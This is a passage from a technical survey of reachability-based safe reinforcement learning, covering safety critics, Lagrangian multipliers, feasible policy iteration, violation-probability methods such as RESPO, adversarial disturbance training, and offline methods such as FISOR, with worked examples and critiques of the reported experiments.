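3. Update the safety critic by reducing ½( Q_h(s, a) − y )², where y = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{ h(s), Q_h(s', π(s')) }.
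4. Update the policy by reducing −Q_r(s, π(s)) + λ(s)Q_h(s, π(s)).
5. Update the multiplier by increasing the same expression, up to the cap.

Step 3 is the discounted update, but it uses the current policy's next action instead of the safest one. The critics must have the highest learning rates, followed by the policy and then the multiplier. If the multiplier changed faster than the safety critic, its updates would reflect the behaviour of an earlier policy.

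In their quadrotor experiment, Yu and colleagues started with learning rates of 10^−4 for the critics, 2 × 10^−5 for the policy and 6 × 10^−7 for the multiplier. They updated the policy only every fourth round and the multiplier every twelfth. With these intervals included, the policy's effective learning rate was initially 20 times lower than the critics', and the multiplier's was 100 times lower than the policy's.

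A second version of the algorithm learns only from the current policy's episodes. It fits the safety critic directly to the largest h recorded from each state to the end of the episode. This avoids the optimistic bias that discounting introduces, but it misses any violation that would occur after the episode ends.

### The convergence theorem and its assumptions

Yu and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges, with probability one, to a locally optimal policy for the constrained problem. They make four assumptions:

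- **Finite process.** There are finitely many states and actions, rewards and constraint values are bounded, and so is the length of an episode.
- **Strict feasibility.** Some setting of the policy's parameters satisfies the constraint from every feasible starting state.
- **Smoothness.** The critics, the policy and the multiplier are differentiable, and their gradients change at a limited rate.
- **Separated step sizes.** Each learning rate has an infinite sum over all updates but a finite sum of squares. The ratio of the policy's rate to the critics' rate goes to zero, and so does the ratio of the multiplier's rate to the policy's.

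Rates of k^−0.6 for the critics, k^−0.8 for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier at update k meet the last assumption. Because these rates differ, the proof can analyse one component at a time. The critics change so quickly that the policy is practically fixed for them, and they converge because their updates are contractions. The policy then descends to a local minimum for a practically fixed multiplier, and the multiplier slowly climbs to a local maximum. The result is a local saddle point, where no small change to the policy can lower the objective and no small change to the multiplier can raise it.

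Neural-network training breaks several of these assumptions, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Their tasks have continuous states and actions, so the process is not finite. It is not known in general whether a network's gradients satisfy the smoothness condition, and they clip the gradients as a substitute. No finite training run can have learning rates with an infinite sum. In the quadrotor experiment, the gap between the critics' and the policy's learning rates narrows during training from a factor of 20 to a factor of 4, although the theorem requires it to widen. The second version of the algorithm uses the same rate for both. Strict feasibility may hold for a large enough network, but the designer cannot check it without knowing Ω.

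Even if all the theorem's assumptions held, the policy could converge to a local optimum that is much worse than the best safe policy. It could also violate the real constraint while satisfying the one the critic has learned, because the discounted update is optimistic.

### The experiments of 2022

The first test used a double integrator, a system whose largest feasible set is known. A double integrator is a point that moves along a line, and its controller sets the acceleration, here between −0.5 and 0.5. The constraint kept both position and velocity between −5 and 5. The point needs a distance of v² to stop from velocity v, so the largest feasible set covers only about 42% of the constraint set. Yu and colleagues computed this set with a grid solver, and in their plot it nearly coincided with the learned set. A predictive controller with a barrier constraint found a smaller set.

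In the second test, a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane had to follow a circle of radius 1 metre, centred 1 metre above the ground, while keeping its height between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Two thirds of the circle lies outside that band, so perfect tracking and safety are incompatible. The agent received 12 numbers per step and controlled two thrusts. Yu and colleagues compared five methods built on the same learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, with five runs each:

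| Method | Violations after training | Tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability constraint | None | Close to the best possible within the band |
| Limit on expected cost, one multiplier | Frequent | Higher reward, by leaving the band |
| Fixed penalty in the reward | Frequent | Higher reward, by leaving the band |
| Barrier function | None | Poor, mostly horizontal flight |
| Safety index | Flew above the upper limit | Poor, mostly horizontal flight |

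The barrier function's failure follows from its parameters. It required dh/dt + 0.1h ≤ 0, so in the middle of the band, where h is −0.5, the quadrotor could approach a limit at no more than 0.05 m/s, although with its motors off, gravity would stop a climb of 1 m/s within about five centimetres. The safety index was also cautious in theory, since its parameters required a hovering quadrotor to stay about 0.32 metres from either limit. The comparison shows how badly a method can perform with poorly guessed parameters, but not how a carefully tuned barrier function would have performed.

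The evaluation was also narrow. Yu and colleagues flew the quadrotor from the same four starting points in every test, and they chose all four so that hovering there was safe. They plotted slices of the learned feasible set but had no exact set to compare them with.

The third test used goal-reaching tasks from Safety Gym. The agent received 76 sensor readings per step in two of the tasks and 112 in the other, where it controlled the 12 joints of a four-legged robot. All the methods had to estimate distances and speeds from the sensors. The reachability method had the fewest violations and earned a return similar to or higher than that of the other constrained methods, while the barrier and safety-index methods kept oscillating around zero violations.

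Yu and colleagues admit that their method causes more violations early in training than some of the alternatives. They attribute this to the agent exploring up to the boundary of the feasible set. Another probable cause is that the multiplier has the slowest learning rate, so training favors reward until the multiplier has grown. The method is meant to be safe once training is complete, while a perfect filter would prevent violations from the first step.

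*Safe Score Matching* (2026) uses the same formulation for policies that generate actions by diffusion. On locomotion tasks with a speed limit, its baselines include the quadrotor algorithm, retuned for training runs of a million steps.

### Oscillating multipliers

The multiplier network came from an earlier method, feasible actor-critic, whose developers had reported that training oscillated. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* gives three reasons for the oscillation. The multiplier adjusts late, so the policy first violates the constraint and then becomes too cautious while the multiplier falls. The network also generalises, so a penalty learned in a dangerous state spreads to safe states nearby. When the policy stops visiting a dangerous state, the network can lose the penalty that kept the policy away.

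The proposed remedy has two parts. The first adds a quadratic penalty to the policy's loss, with a coefficient ρ. The weight on the safety term then becomes

max{ 0, λ(s) + ρV_h^π(s) }.

If λ(s) is zero, ρ is 0.2 and V_h^π(s) suddenly rises to 5, the weight immediately becomes 1, and the policy responds before the multiplier changes. The second part changes how the multiplier network learns. A gradient step on the network's parameters changes λ(s) by an amount that depends on the shape of the network. The new method instead calculates the target for λ(s) from the expression above and trains the network to predict it. The multipliers provably converge under standard assumptions, and in experiments the method was safer and achieved higher return than existing methods.

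A statewise multiplier may not always be necessary. *EigenSafe* (2025), which presents a method for assessing safety in stochastic systems, notes that its multiplier should in theory depend on the state and the action. In its experiments, however, a single number grew large enough during training to enforce the constraint.

For the braking car, a single large multiplier λ keeps every feasible state safe but makes the car brake fully at every distance. If the penalty applies only to violations, so that the car minimises a² + λ max{ 0, Q_h } with λ = 3, the car brakes at exactly the lowest feasible rate at each distance from 40 metres upwards, and fully below that. One multiplier is enough here because the penalty is zero once the action is feasible. It must still be larger than every multiplier in the table, and a learned critic must be accurate at the boundary where the penalty becomes zero.

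The statewise multiplier λ(s) also indicates how dangerous a state is, with larger values meaning more danger. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), on motion planning for self-driving cars, combines the statewise version with a safety index and treats any λ(s) above a threshold as infinite.

### A policy's feasible set and the largest one

During training, a violation can occur because the state is infeasible or because the policy is bad. In their feasibility theory, first published in 2024, Yang and colleagues separate these cases and add a third, in which the designer has given the agent the wrong constraint.

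They distinguish the real-world constraint, h ≤ 0 at every step, from the one the agent uses during optimisation. A state is initially feasible if some policy satisfies the second constraint from there. It is endlessly feasible if the agent can also keep satisfying that constraint at every later step, whichever permitted action it takes. For example, the controller that plans only five steps ahead starts from states that are initially but not endlessly feasible.

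A policy's feasible set lies within the largest feasible set, so training can expand it only up to that limit. For the car at 20 m/s, better braking can reduce the safe distance from 80 metres to a minimum of 40.

Yang and colleagues describe two ways to turn a safety value function into a constraint:

- **The current policy's function.** The agent requires V_h^π(s) ≤ 0 for the policy π that it is optimising. This is the constraint of Yu and colleagues. The states that can satisfy it are exactly the largest feasible set, but the function changes whenever the policy does.
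- **An earlier policy's function.** The agent keeps the function of a fixed policy π_k and requires it to be at most zero in both the present and the next state. The function stays the same during the update, but the agent cannot use states outside the feasible set of π_k.

They tested the second kind on the braking car from their tutorial, which can decelerate at 10 m/s² on a dry road. The fixed policy was full braking, and a formula gives its safety function exactly. Since the agent did not have to learn this function, the experiment isolates the effect of an undertrained policy. The learned policy was safe in only a small part of the largest feasible set after 10 training iterations, and in nearly all of it after 10,000.

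In the same task, two constraints with the same feasible set can lead to different behaviour. Yang and colleagues also used a barrier function equal to V_h*, which had to stay below 90% of its present (negative) value at the next step. At 20 m/s, the car covers two metres per step and needs 20 metres to stop. The barrier constraint forces it to start braking 40 metres from the obstacle, whereas the reachability constraint allows it to coast until 22 metres. The reachability constraint reduces the reward less, but it leaves a margin of only one step for error.

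### Feasible policy iteration

The second kind of constraint leads to an algorithm without multipliers. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that a Lagrangian method guarantees nothing about the policies it produces before it converges, and that its reward and violations oscillate on the way. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

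1. Compute the reward value of the current policy.
2. Compute its safety function, and from that its feasible set.
3. Improve the policy separately in two regions. Outside the feasible set, choose the action that most reduces the predicted violation. Inside it, choose the action with the highest reward value among those that keep the next state in the set.

For the car that always brakes at 2.5 m/s², the feasible set at 20 m/s begins 80 metres from the wall. Closer than that, step 3 switches to full braking, which makes the new policy safe from 40 metres. Beyond 80 metres, the car may brake more gently as long as it stays in the old set. In this example, one round finds the largest feasible set, but the policy needs at least one more to use the whole set for reward.

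A policy update never shrinks the feasible set. Let F(s) be the larger of V_h^π(s) and zero, so that F is zero exactly in the old policy's feasible set. Under the new policy, F does not increase from one state to the next. Inside the set, F stays at zero because the next state is also in the set. Outside the set, the old action already kept F from increasing, and the new action is at least as good. The worst violation along the new policy's trajectory from s is therefore at most F(s), which is zero for every state in the old set.

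The same kind of argument shows that the reward value never decreases at any state in the old set. For finite deterministic processes, Yang and colleagues also prove that the error in the safety function shrinks at least as fast as γ^k after k rounds. The reward value approaches, at the same rate, the best value achievable within the initial feasible set, and the same argument applies from any later, larger set.

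The proof of this speed requires a safety function that has exactly the right sign and an update that is a contraction. V_h^π has the right sign, but its update is not a contraction. The usual discounting makes the update a contraction but can give the wrong sign. For their experiments with neural networks, Yang and colleagues instead used γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. This meets both requirements but, like the cost critic, is zero in every safe state. They therefore counted a state as feasible if the estimate was below 0.1. With γ = 0.99, this includes states whose first violation is 230 or more steps ahead.

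Feasible policy iteration was tested on twelve tasks. On four grid worlds, it quickly reached zero violations and the best return, while a Lagrangian version of Q-learning oscillated. On four control tasks, each method was trained three times, and episodes started from a grid of feasible states. Feasible policy iteration had no violations on any of them, while CPO violated the constraint in every lane-keeping episode and a Lagrangian method did so in about 9% of the quadrotor episodes. On four Safety Gym tasks, feasible policy iteration still had some violations, though the number was close to zero.

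These results support the criticism of methods with a single multiplier, but they do not show whether feasible policy iteration is better than the method of Yu and colleagues, which was not among the baselines. The guarantee that the feasible set only grows applies to exact updates. If a network estimates the set incorrectly in step 2, the update can lose states that were safe before.

A large feasible set can include many states that are useless for the task, such as a car parked safely away from its destination. In *Feasible Reachable Policy Iteration*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore restrict the search further, to states from which the policy reaches a goal before it violates the constraint. Their function is γ^N if the policy reaches the goal first, −γ^N if it violates the constraint first, and zero if it never does either, where N is the number of steps until the first of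 these events. On tasks that included Safety Gym, this reduced the number of samples the agent needed without making it less safe. But the function covers only the time up to the goal, so a car that crosses the finish line too fast to stop before the wall behind it still gets a positive value.

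## Random and adversarial dynamics, and recovery after a violation, from 2023

The methods so far mostly assume that a state and an action determine the next state, so a policy has one trajectory from each state. If gusts or patches of ice change the motion at random, the same policy has many trajectories, some safe and some not. One response is to learn the probability of a violation instead of its size. Another is to assume only a bound on the disturbance and train a second agent to find the worst disturbance within that bound. The work on probabilities also raised the separate question of whether an agent that has violated the constraint will return to safety.

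### Averaging the worst value

The simplest extension of the recursion replaces the next state's value with its average:

V(s) = max{ h(s), E[V(s')] }.

Suppose a robot stands one metre from a ledge, so that h = −1. With probability 0.9, its next step takes it to a place ten metres from the ledge, where it stays. With probability 0.1, it falls, and h is +5 from then on. The average next value is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 5 = −8.5, so the recursion gives max(−1, −8.5) = −1. But the worst value is −1 if the robot stays safe and +5 if it falls, so the expected worst value is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4. The recursion underestimates this because it averages before taking the maximum.

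Ganai and colleagues' survey describes the function learned this way as the expected maximum cost, but it is only a lower bound on that quantity. Even the exact expected maximum would fail as a safety test. In this example it is negative, although the robot falls one time in ten, because the margin on the safe trajectory outweighs the fall. Counting every safe value as zero prevents this, but the average is then positive wherever there is any risk. If the gusts are normally distributed, and so have no upper limit, the average can be positive in every state.

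Rao and colleagues' recursion, which covers random transitions and an adversary together, also takes the average inside the maximum. Their convergence proof assumes that sampled targets are correct on average. In the ledge example, however, a target computed from one sampled next state is −1 nine times out of ten and +5 otherwise, so the average target is −0.4 instead of the correct −1. The assumption holds if the algorithm can compute the average over next states, or if the transitions are not random.

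### The probability of ever violating the constraint

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace h with an indicator that equals 1 in a violation and 0 otherwise. The expected maximum of the indicator is the probability that the policy ever violates the constraint:

φ^π(s) = E[ max over t ≥ 0 of 1{h(s_t) > 0} ].

This function has an exact recursion:

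φ^π(s) = max{ 1{h(s) > 0}, E[φ^π(s')] }.

If the present state violates the constraint, both sides equal 1. If it doesn't, the indicator is 0, the maximum has no effect, and the probability equals its average over the next states. For the robot at the ledge, this gives the correct value of 0.1.

The definition follows earlier work on probabilistic reachability, including a 2008 paper by Alessandro Abate and others. With a discount factor, the recursion is also the state-only version of the risk critic in Recovery RL. Its role in the learning objective was new in 2023.

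Any constant risk of failure per step, however small, makes failure certain over an unlimited future. A robot with a 0.001 chance of failure at every step fails within 1,000 steps with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. In a safe state, the discounted recursion is φ = γ(0.001 + 0.999φ), which gives only 9% for γ = 0.99. The table compares this robot with one that is a thousand times safer.

| γ | Failure chance 0.001 per step | Failure chance 0.000001 per step |
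|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9% | 0.01% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.9999 | 91% | 1% |
| 1 (no discount) | 100% | 100% |

Without a discount, the two robots have the same value, so the agent couldn't learn to prefer the safer one. With a discount, the value is the probability of failing before the episode ends, if the episode ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. For γ = 0.99, the average episode lasts about 100 steps. The 9% is therefore the correct risk for these short episodes, but someone who reads it as the risk over the robot's working life will badly underestimate the danger.

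*RECREG* (2026) uses a fixed horizon instead. Its critic learns the probability of a violation within the next H steps, with a separate function for each number of steps remaining, and a filter allows an action if this probability is below a threshold. For H = 100, the first robot's value is 9.5%. This probability is easier to explain to an operator, but it doesn't include violations after step 100.

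### An objective weighted by the probability

Ganai and colleagues call their method Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization, or RESPO. Let the cost c(s) be the size of the violation, max{0, h(s)}, and let V_c^π(s) be its expected discounted sum. Let φ*(s) be the violation probability under the safest policy. The problem is to

maximise E[ (1 − φ*(s)) V_r^π(s) − φ*(s) V_c^π(s) ]

subject to V_c^π(s) = 0, with probability 1 − φ*(s), for every starting state s.

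Without randomness, φ* is either 0 or 1, and this becomes the two-part objective of Yu and colleagues with V_c in place of V_h. With randomness, the constraint is hard to interpret, because V_c^π(s) is already an average and therefore a fixed number for each state. The loss that the algorithm minimises is clearer. With p(s) as the learned estimate of φ*(s), it is

(1 − p(s)) [ −V_r^π(s) + λV_c^π(s) ] + p(s) V_c^π(s).

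Dividing by 1 − p shows that each unit of cost counts λ + p/(1 − p) times as much as a unit of reward. This weight varies with the state, even though λ is a single number. If λ is 5, the weight is 5.1 where p is 0.09 and 14 where p is 0.9. Where p is 1, reward doesn't count. Each update raises λ in proportion to (1 − p)V_c, so starting states in which a violation is certain no longer increase it.

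If every state has some risk, however, V_c is positive everywhere and λ still rises until it reaches its cap. The convergence theorem assumes that a zero-cost policy exists, but only for starting states where φ* is zero. If the noise is unbounded, there may be no such states.

"Safest" also has two meanings. In the 2023 paper, the safest policy has the lowest expected cost, while in the later survey it has the lowest probability of a violation. A policy that always leads to a violation of size 1 is safer by the first definition than one with a 10% chance of a violation of size 100, but much less safe by the second.

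The algorithm learns at four different speeds. The experiments started with these learning rates:

| Learned quantity | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|
| Reward critic and cost critic | 10^−3 |
| Policy | 3 × 10^−4 |
| Violation probability p | 10^−4 |
| Multiplier λ | 5 × 10^−5 |

The proof that training converges to a locally optimal policy follows that of Yu and colleagues but adds one more level of separated learning rates. The probability p has to change more slowly than the policy because p should describe the safest policy, but its training data come from the current one. By the time p changes, the policy has adapted to the current p and λ, and a large λ keeps the policy close to the safest one.

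Errors in p then tend to correct themselves. If p is too low in an infeasible state, the agent violates the constraint there and p rises. If p is too high in a feasible state, the policy ignores reward and minimises cost, which brings the cost to zero and lowers p.

Changing the learning rate of p by a factor of ten in either direction cut the reward by about half in two Safety Gym tasks, and a factor of 100 reduced it to almost nothing. When the rate was too high, p described the current policy instead of the safest one. When it was too low, λ grew very large before p could identify the infeasible states.

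### Returning to safety

RESPO also uses V_c instead of V_h because, even without randomness, minimising V_h can give an agent no reason to return within the limits after a violation. In the double integrator example, a point has an acceleration of at most 0.5 and limits of 5 on its position and velocity. At position 4 with velocity 3, it can't stop in time, and full braking brings it to rest at 13, eight units beyond the limit. V_h is 8 there whether the point returns or stays for ever, because h is already 8. The same acceleration would bring the point back within the limits in under six seconds.

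V_h can favour a path that never recovers over one that does. For example, it favours a path with a violation of 1 at every step forever over a path with a violation of 2 at the present step and none afterwards.

| Path | Worst violation | Total cost, γ = 0.99 | Total cost, γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 once, then none | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 for ever | 1 | 100 | 1.67 |

The worst violation ranks the second path as better. Cumulative cost reverses the order, but only if γ is above 0.5.

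Ganai and colleagues prove a general version for deterministic processes. If some policy can reach its feasible set from s in finitely many steps, then for every γ close enough to 1, the optimal policy for their objective also reaches its feasible set, at the lowest possible discounted cost. The proof compares two bounds. If recovery takes k steps and no violation exceeds c_max, its cost is at most

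c_max (1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ).

A path that never recovers keeps violating the constraint. If its violations are at least c_min and at most w steps apart, its cost is at least

c_min γ^w / (1 − γ^w).

As γ approaches 1, the first bound approaches k times c_max, while the second grows without limit, so recovery eventually costs less.

How close γ must be to 1 depends on the problem. Suppose recovery means a violation of 2 for k steps, and the alternative is a violation of 1 for ever. Recovery gives a smaller discounted sum of violations only if γ^k is above one half. This allows recoveries of up to 68 steps with γ = 0.99 and up to 692 with γ = 0.999. If recovery takes longer, the optimal agent stays at a violation of 1 for ever. The proof also needs a single bound on w that covers all policies, which is guaranteed when the number of states is finite. The proof does not extend to the random case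 that motivated the method, because an agent that always faces some risk has no feasible set to return to.

Because V_c adds up costs instead of taking the worst value, it treats ten violations of 1 like a single violation of 10, apart from discounting. The agent may therefore choose a short, severe violation over a long, mild one. Adding up costs makes sense for a motor that wears out gradually, but if a robot arm is pressing on someone's hand, the peak force matters more, and V_h gives the better ranking. Like any cost critic, V_c also doesn't measure the safety margin in safe states.

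*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) connects the two kinds of measure by summing reachability values along the trajectory. With suitable scaling, this sum plus the immediate cost is an upper bound on the discounted cumulative cost. The sum also includes contributions from safe states that lead to a violation, so it penalises approaching a violation as well as the time spent in one.

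### The experiments of 2023

Ganai and colleagues compared RESPO with seven other constrained methods on six simulated tasks. They ran each method five times per task, with nine million steps in each run.

| Task | What the agent must avoid | Result for RESPO |
|---|---|---|
| CarGoal (Safety Gym) | Hazards and fragile objects | Highest reward of the constrained methods, some violations |
| PointButton (Safety Gym) | Moving obstacles, hazards, wrong buttons | Second-highest reward, few violations compared with most rivals |
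| BallRun (PyBullet) | Speeding and leaving the permitted area | Among the highest rewards, almost no violations |
| DroneCircle (PyBullet) | Leaving a safety zone | Second-highest reward, almost no violations |
| HalfCheetah (MuJoCo) | Running too far backwards | Highest reward, no violations |
| Reacher (MuJoCo) | An unsafe region | Good reward, second-fewest violations |

In PointButton, Yu and colleagues' method earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. In DroneCircle, a Lagrangian method with a single multiplier earned more reward but had far more violations.

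In two further comparisons, the researchers tested the parts of the method separately on four of the tasks. When they kept p but put V_h back in place of V_c, violations rose sharply. When they kept V_c but removed p, leaving a Lagrangian method with a cost budget of zero, there were few violations but very little reward. Both parts therefore seem necessary.

The scoring somewhat favours RESPO over the method of Yu and colleagues, because the experiments measured safety by cumulative cost, which RESPO minimises directly. The six tasks also provide limited evidence on random dynamics, because the researchers report adding noise only to DroneCircle (5% Gaussian noise at each step), and much of the randomness in the other tasks came from the policies themselves.

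They also showed that RESPO brought the moving point back into the feasible set, while the method based on V_h did not. But they set the cost to 1 for every violation, whatever its size, so V_h was close to 1 throughout the infeasible set and gave the policy almost no direction. A graded constraint function would have been a fairer test, although the example of the point at rest shows that it would not guarantee a return to the feasible set either.

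In another demonstration, two drones had to pass through a narrow tunnel one at a time. Avoiding the walls had first priority, keeping more than 0.5 metres apart came second, and staying within 0.8 metres for communication was desirable but not required. RESPO learned a violation probability for each of the first two constraints and nested them, so that the second affected the policy only to the extent that the first was achievable. In the trajectory shown, the drones never touched the walls but briefly came too close to each other. Drones trained with three other methods hit the walls.

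*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses RESPO as a baseline for a problem in which the agent has to reach a goal safely at the lowest total cost. On two deterministic tasks, the new method had lower costs than RESPO and reached the goal about as often or more often.

### Training against an adversary

A designer who can bound the disturbance but doesn't know its probabilities can keep V_h. The discrete form of the Isaacs equation adds a maximum over the disturbance w:

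V_h*(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of max over w of V_h*(f(s, a, w)) }.

The discounted version is still a contraction, by the same argument as without a disturbance. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses this kind of recursion for cars.

The difficulty is finding the worst disturbance without a grid. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, train a second policy to choose it. The controller and the disturbance policy play against each other in simulation:

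1. Draw a disturbance policy from a leaderboard of past ones, favouring those that most often cause failures.
2. Simulate an episode and store the states, actions, disturbances and constraint values.
3. Update a critic Q_h(s, a, w) towards the discounted target.
4. Update the disturbance policy to raise Q_h and, less often, the controller to lower it.
5. From time to time, play all stored controllers against all stored disturbance policies, and drop the weakest of each.

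The controller updates more slowly than the disturbance policy, which gives the disturbance policy time to adapt and preserves the advantage it has in the equation. The leaderboard keeps the controller from learning to beat only the latest disturbance policy.

Hsu and colleagues chose a problem small enough to solve on a grid, so that they could check the answer. A small car with five state variables drives along a road with five obstacles, and the disturbance can alter the rate of change of every variable. The grid solution has 91 million values and takes up 0.7 gigabytes, while the networks take up 284 kilobytes. As the disturbances grew stronger, controllers trained without disturbances, or with random ones, quickly became unsafe. The controller trained against the strongest adversary came close to the grid solution.

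The learned critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and wrongly rejected safe states at a rate of 20.4%. Many of these rejections may reflect the learned controller's weakness, since it failed against the true worst disturbance from 10.4% of the states that the best controller could have kept safe. Simulations against the learned adversary also missed some failures, ending safely from 12% of the states where the learned controller fails in the true worst case. An agent that relies on such simulations will therefore sometimes accept a dangerous action.

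The researchers then used the results in safety filters and tested the filters against the worst disturbance from the grid solution. They started the tests from 395 states where the learned controller could stay safe but the task policy alone could not.

| Filter | Safe episodes |
|---|---|
| Sign of the critic | 94% |
| Critic with a margin of 0.05 | 100% |
| Simulation against the learned adversary | 99% |
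| Check against all disturbances within the bound, 50 steps ahead | 100% |

Only the last filter has a proof. It computes a region around the learned controller's planned path that contains every position the disturbances could produce, and accepts the action if this region misses all obstacles. The proof guarantees safety for the length of the check plus one step, or forever if the region ends inside a set already known to be safe. The proof needs a model of the dynamics and a correct bound, but it doesn't need a good adversary.

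Training two opposing policies together can also fail to converge. *MAGICS* (2024) addresses this with updates that account for how the critic and the two policies affect each other, and proves that training converges to an equilibrium if it starts near one.

### When each guarantee is too cautious

The adversarial guarantee holds for every disturbance within the bound, however unlikely. A probability accounts for the rarity of extreme disturbances, but it applies only to the distribution that produced the training data. This difference can matter a lot, as it does for the car on the wet road, which is travelling at 20 m/s, 47 metres from the wall. The road reduces the car's braking of 5 m/s² by 0 to 1 m/s².

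| Assumption about the lost braking | Result at 47 metres |
|---|---|
| An adversary chooses it at every instant | Infeasible, since the car needs 50 metres |
| It takes a new random value every 0.1 seconds | Crash probability below 1 in 100,000 |
| It takes one random value for the whole stop | Crash probability about 26% |

The random values are evenly distributed between 0 and 1 in both cases. If they change ten times per second, they average out and the car stops after about 44 metres, so the adversarial analysis is too cautious. If the road is equally slippery all the way, the values don't average out, and the analysis correctly rejects the state. A designer who learns a probability from data with rapidly changing friction would dangerously underestimate it for a uniformly icy road.

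The probabilistic method becomes too cautious when the designer requires a violation probability of zero and the noise is unbounded, because the agent may then have no acceptable action. The adversarial method avoids this only by assuming a bound on the noise. If the noise is normally distributed and the bound is three standard deviations, there is a 93% chance that at least one disturbance in 1,000 steps exceeds it. One such disturbance may not cause a crash, but the guarantee no longer applies after it.

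### Unknown tasks

In the last row of the table, the lost braking is fixed but initially unknown, and the car could estimate it by braking gently. If the estimate shows that the loss is at most 0.5 m/s², the car needs no more than 44.4 metres to stop and is safe at 47 metres. The same speed and distance can therefore be safe or unsafe depending on the information the agent has.

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, therefore define safety over both the physical state x and the belief b, a probability distribution over the possible tasks. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Here, tasks may differ in their dynamics, reward or constraint. The safety value P(x, b) is the highest achievable probability of never violating the constraint:

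P(x, b) = 1{h(x) ≤ 0} · max over a of E[ P(x', b') ].

The agent uses Bayes' rule to update its old belief to b' after observing the next state, reward and constraint value. An action can therefore raise P just by revealing which task the agent faces.

The discounted version is again the probability of staying safe until a random stopping time. For the robot with a failure chance of 0.001 per step and γ = 0.99, this probability is 91%, the complement of the 9% above. Li and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy, the discounted version converges to the true probability as γ approaches 1.

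*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) included a robot's learning process in an adversarial safety analysis. Li and colleagues later used probabilities instead, so a very unlikely task has little influence on the value.

In their algorithm, a neural network summarises the interaction so far as a distribution over a few hidden variables. The agent draws one sample from this distribution at each step, and a filter replaces the task policy's action if the action's safety value for that sample is too low. The theory averages over the whole distribution, whereas a single sample can miss an unlikely but dangerous task. The safety critic that gives these values also constrains the task policy during training.

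The experiments used the simulated HalfCheetah robot with a speed limit. In the first, the robot had to run forwards or backwards. In the second, it had to match a target speed between 0 and 3, with a limit of 1.5. Training used 100 target speeds, and testing used 30 others. The new method had almost no violations in either experiment and earned competitive rewards. A Lagrangian method with the same kind of adaptation reduced violations but did not bring them close to zero.

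These results support the safety critic more than the use of beliefs. Within each experiment, the tasks differed only in reward and shared the same robot and speed limit, so the true safety value did not depend on the belief. Tasks with different friction, or with different limits that the agent has to discover, would test the role of beliefs in the theory.

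## Learning from recorded data and with more expressive policies, 2024 to 2026

Most of the methods so far collect new data as they train, so the agent violates the constraint many times before it learns not to. That is acceptable in a simulator but not in a chemical plant or on a public road. Offline reinforcement learning avoids these violations because the agent learns from a fixed dataset, recorded from another controller such as a human driver, and tries no actions of its own until training is over. Each entry in the dataset holds a state s, an action a, the reward, the constraint value h(s) and the next state s'.

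A fixed dataset also removes the usual way of correcting a safety critic. If an online agent's critic rates a state as feasible when a violation is unavoidable from there, the agent will eventually visit that state and violate the constraint, and the recorded violation raises Q_h. In offline training, the error remains until the policy controls the real machine.

### Why unseen actions look safe

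The safety critic's update requires the minimum of Q_h over all actions in the next state. The dataset usually contains only a few of those actions, so the network has to extrapolate to the rest.

Suppose a car can no longer avoid a crash, and each of its ten possible actions has a true Q_h of +1. The data contain two of these actions, and the critic is accurate for both. For the other eight, its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each of these eight estimates has a 16% chance of falling below zero, and the chance that at least one does is 75%. The state's value is the minimum over all ten estimates, so the critic will probably classify the state as feasible, and later updates pass the low value back to the states that lead there. Estimates that are too high do not offset this error, because they do not affect the minimum.

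### Estimating V_h* from recorded actions

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, avoid the problem by never evaluating an unrecorded action when they train the critic. Their method, FISOR, learns a separate network V_h(s) by asymmetric regression. For each recorded state and action, let u = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s). The network minimises the average of

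|τ − 1{u > 0}| u², with τ between 0.5 and 1.

With τ = 0.9, the squared error has a weight of 0.9 if the recorded action is safer than V_h(s) and 0.1 if it is more dangerous, so V_h(s) ends up near the low end of the recorded values. If three recorded actions have Q_h values of −4, +2 and +5, ordinary regression gives their mean, +1, and this asymmetric regression gives −2.6. As τ approaches 1, the result approaches −4, the lowest recorded value. FISOR then trains Q_h by ordinary regression towards the usual discounted target, with V_h(s') in place of the minimum over actions. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* applies the same asymmetric regression to data from extreme driving.

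The regression biases V_h towards caution, because V_h stays above the lowest recorded value, while discounting biases it towards optimism. The scale of h affects both errors. The benchmark data record only whether a violation occurred, so *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) follows FISOR in constructing h from this record, with −1 for safe states and 25 for violations. With γ = 0.99, a state's value is then positive up to 324 steps before an inevitable violation, compared with 68 steps for labels of −1 and +1. But the large label also has a strong effect on the regression. Suppose some recorded actions in a state cause a violation at the next step and the others never lead to one. With τ = 0.9, V_h is at most zero only if at least 73% of the recorded actions are safe, so a state can count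 as infeasible even though the data contain many safe actions for it.

### Two weightings and a diffusion policy

FISOR learns the reward critic with the mirror image of this regression, so that V_r(s) lies near the highest recorded Q_r. The difference A_r = Q_r − V_r, called the advantage, measures how good an action is for the task, and A_h = Q_h − V_h measures how dangerous it is. The sign of V_h then decides how much each recorded action counts when the policy learns to imitate the data:

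| State | Recorded action | Weight w(s, a) |
|---|---|---|
| V_h(s) ≤ 0 | Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0 | exp(α₁ A_r(s, a)) |
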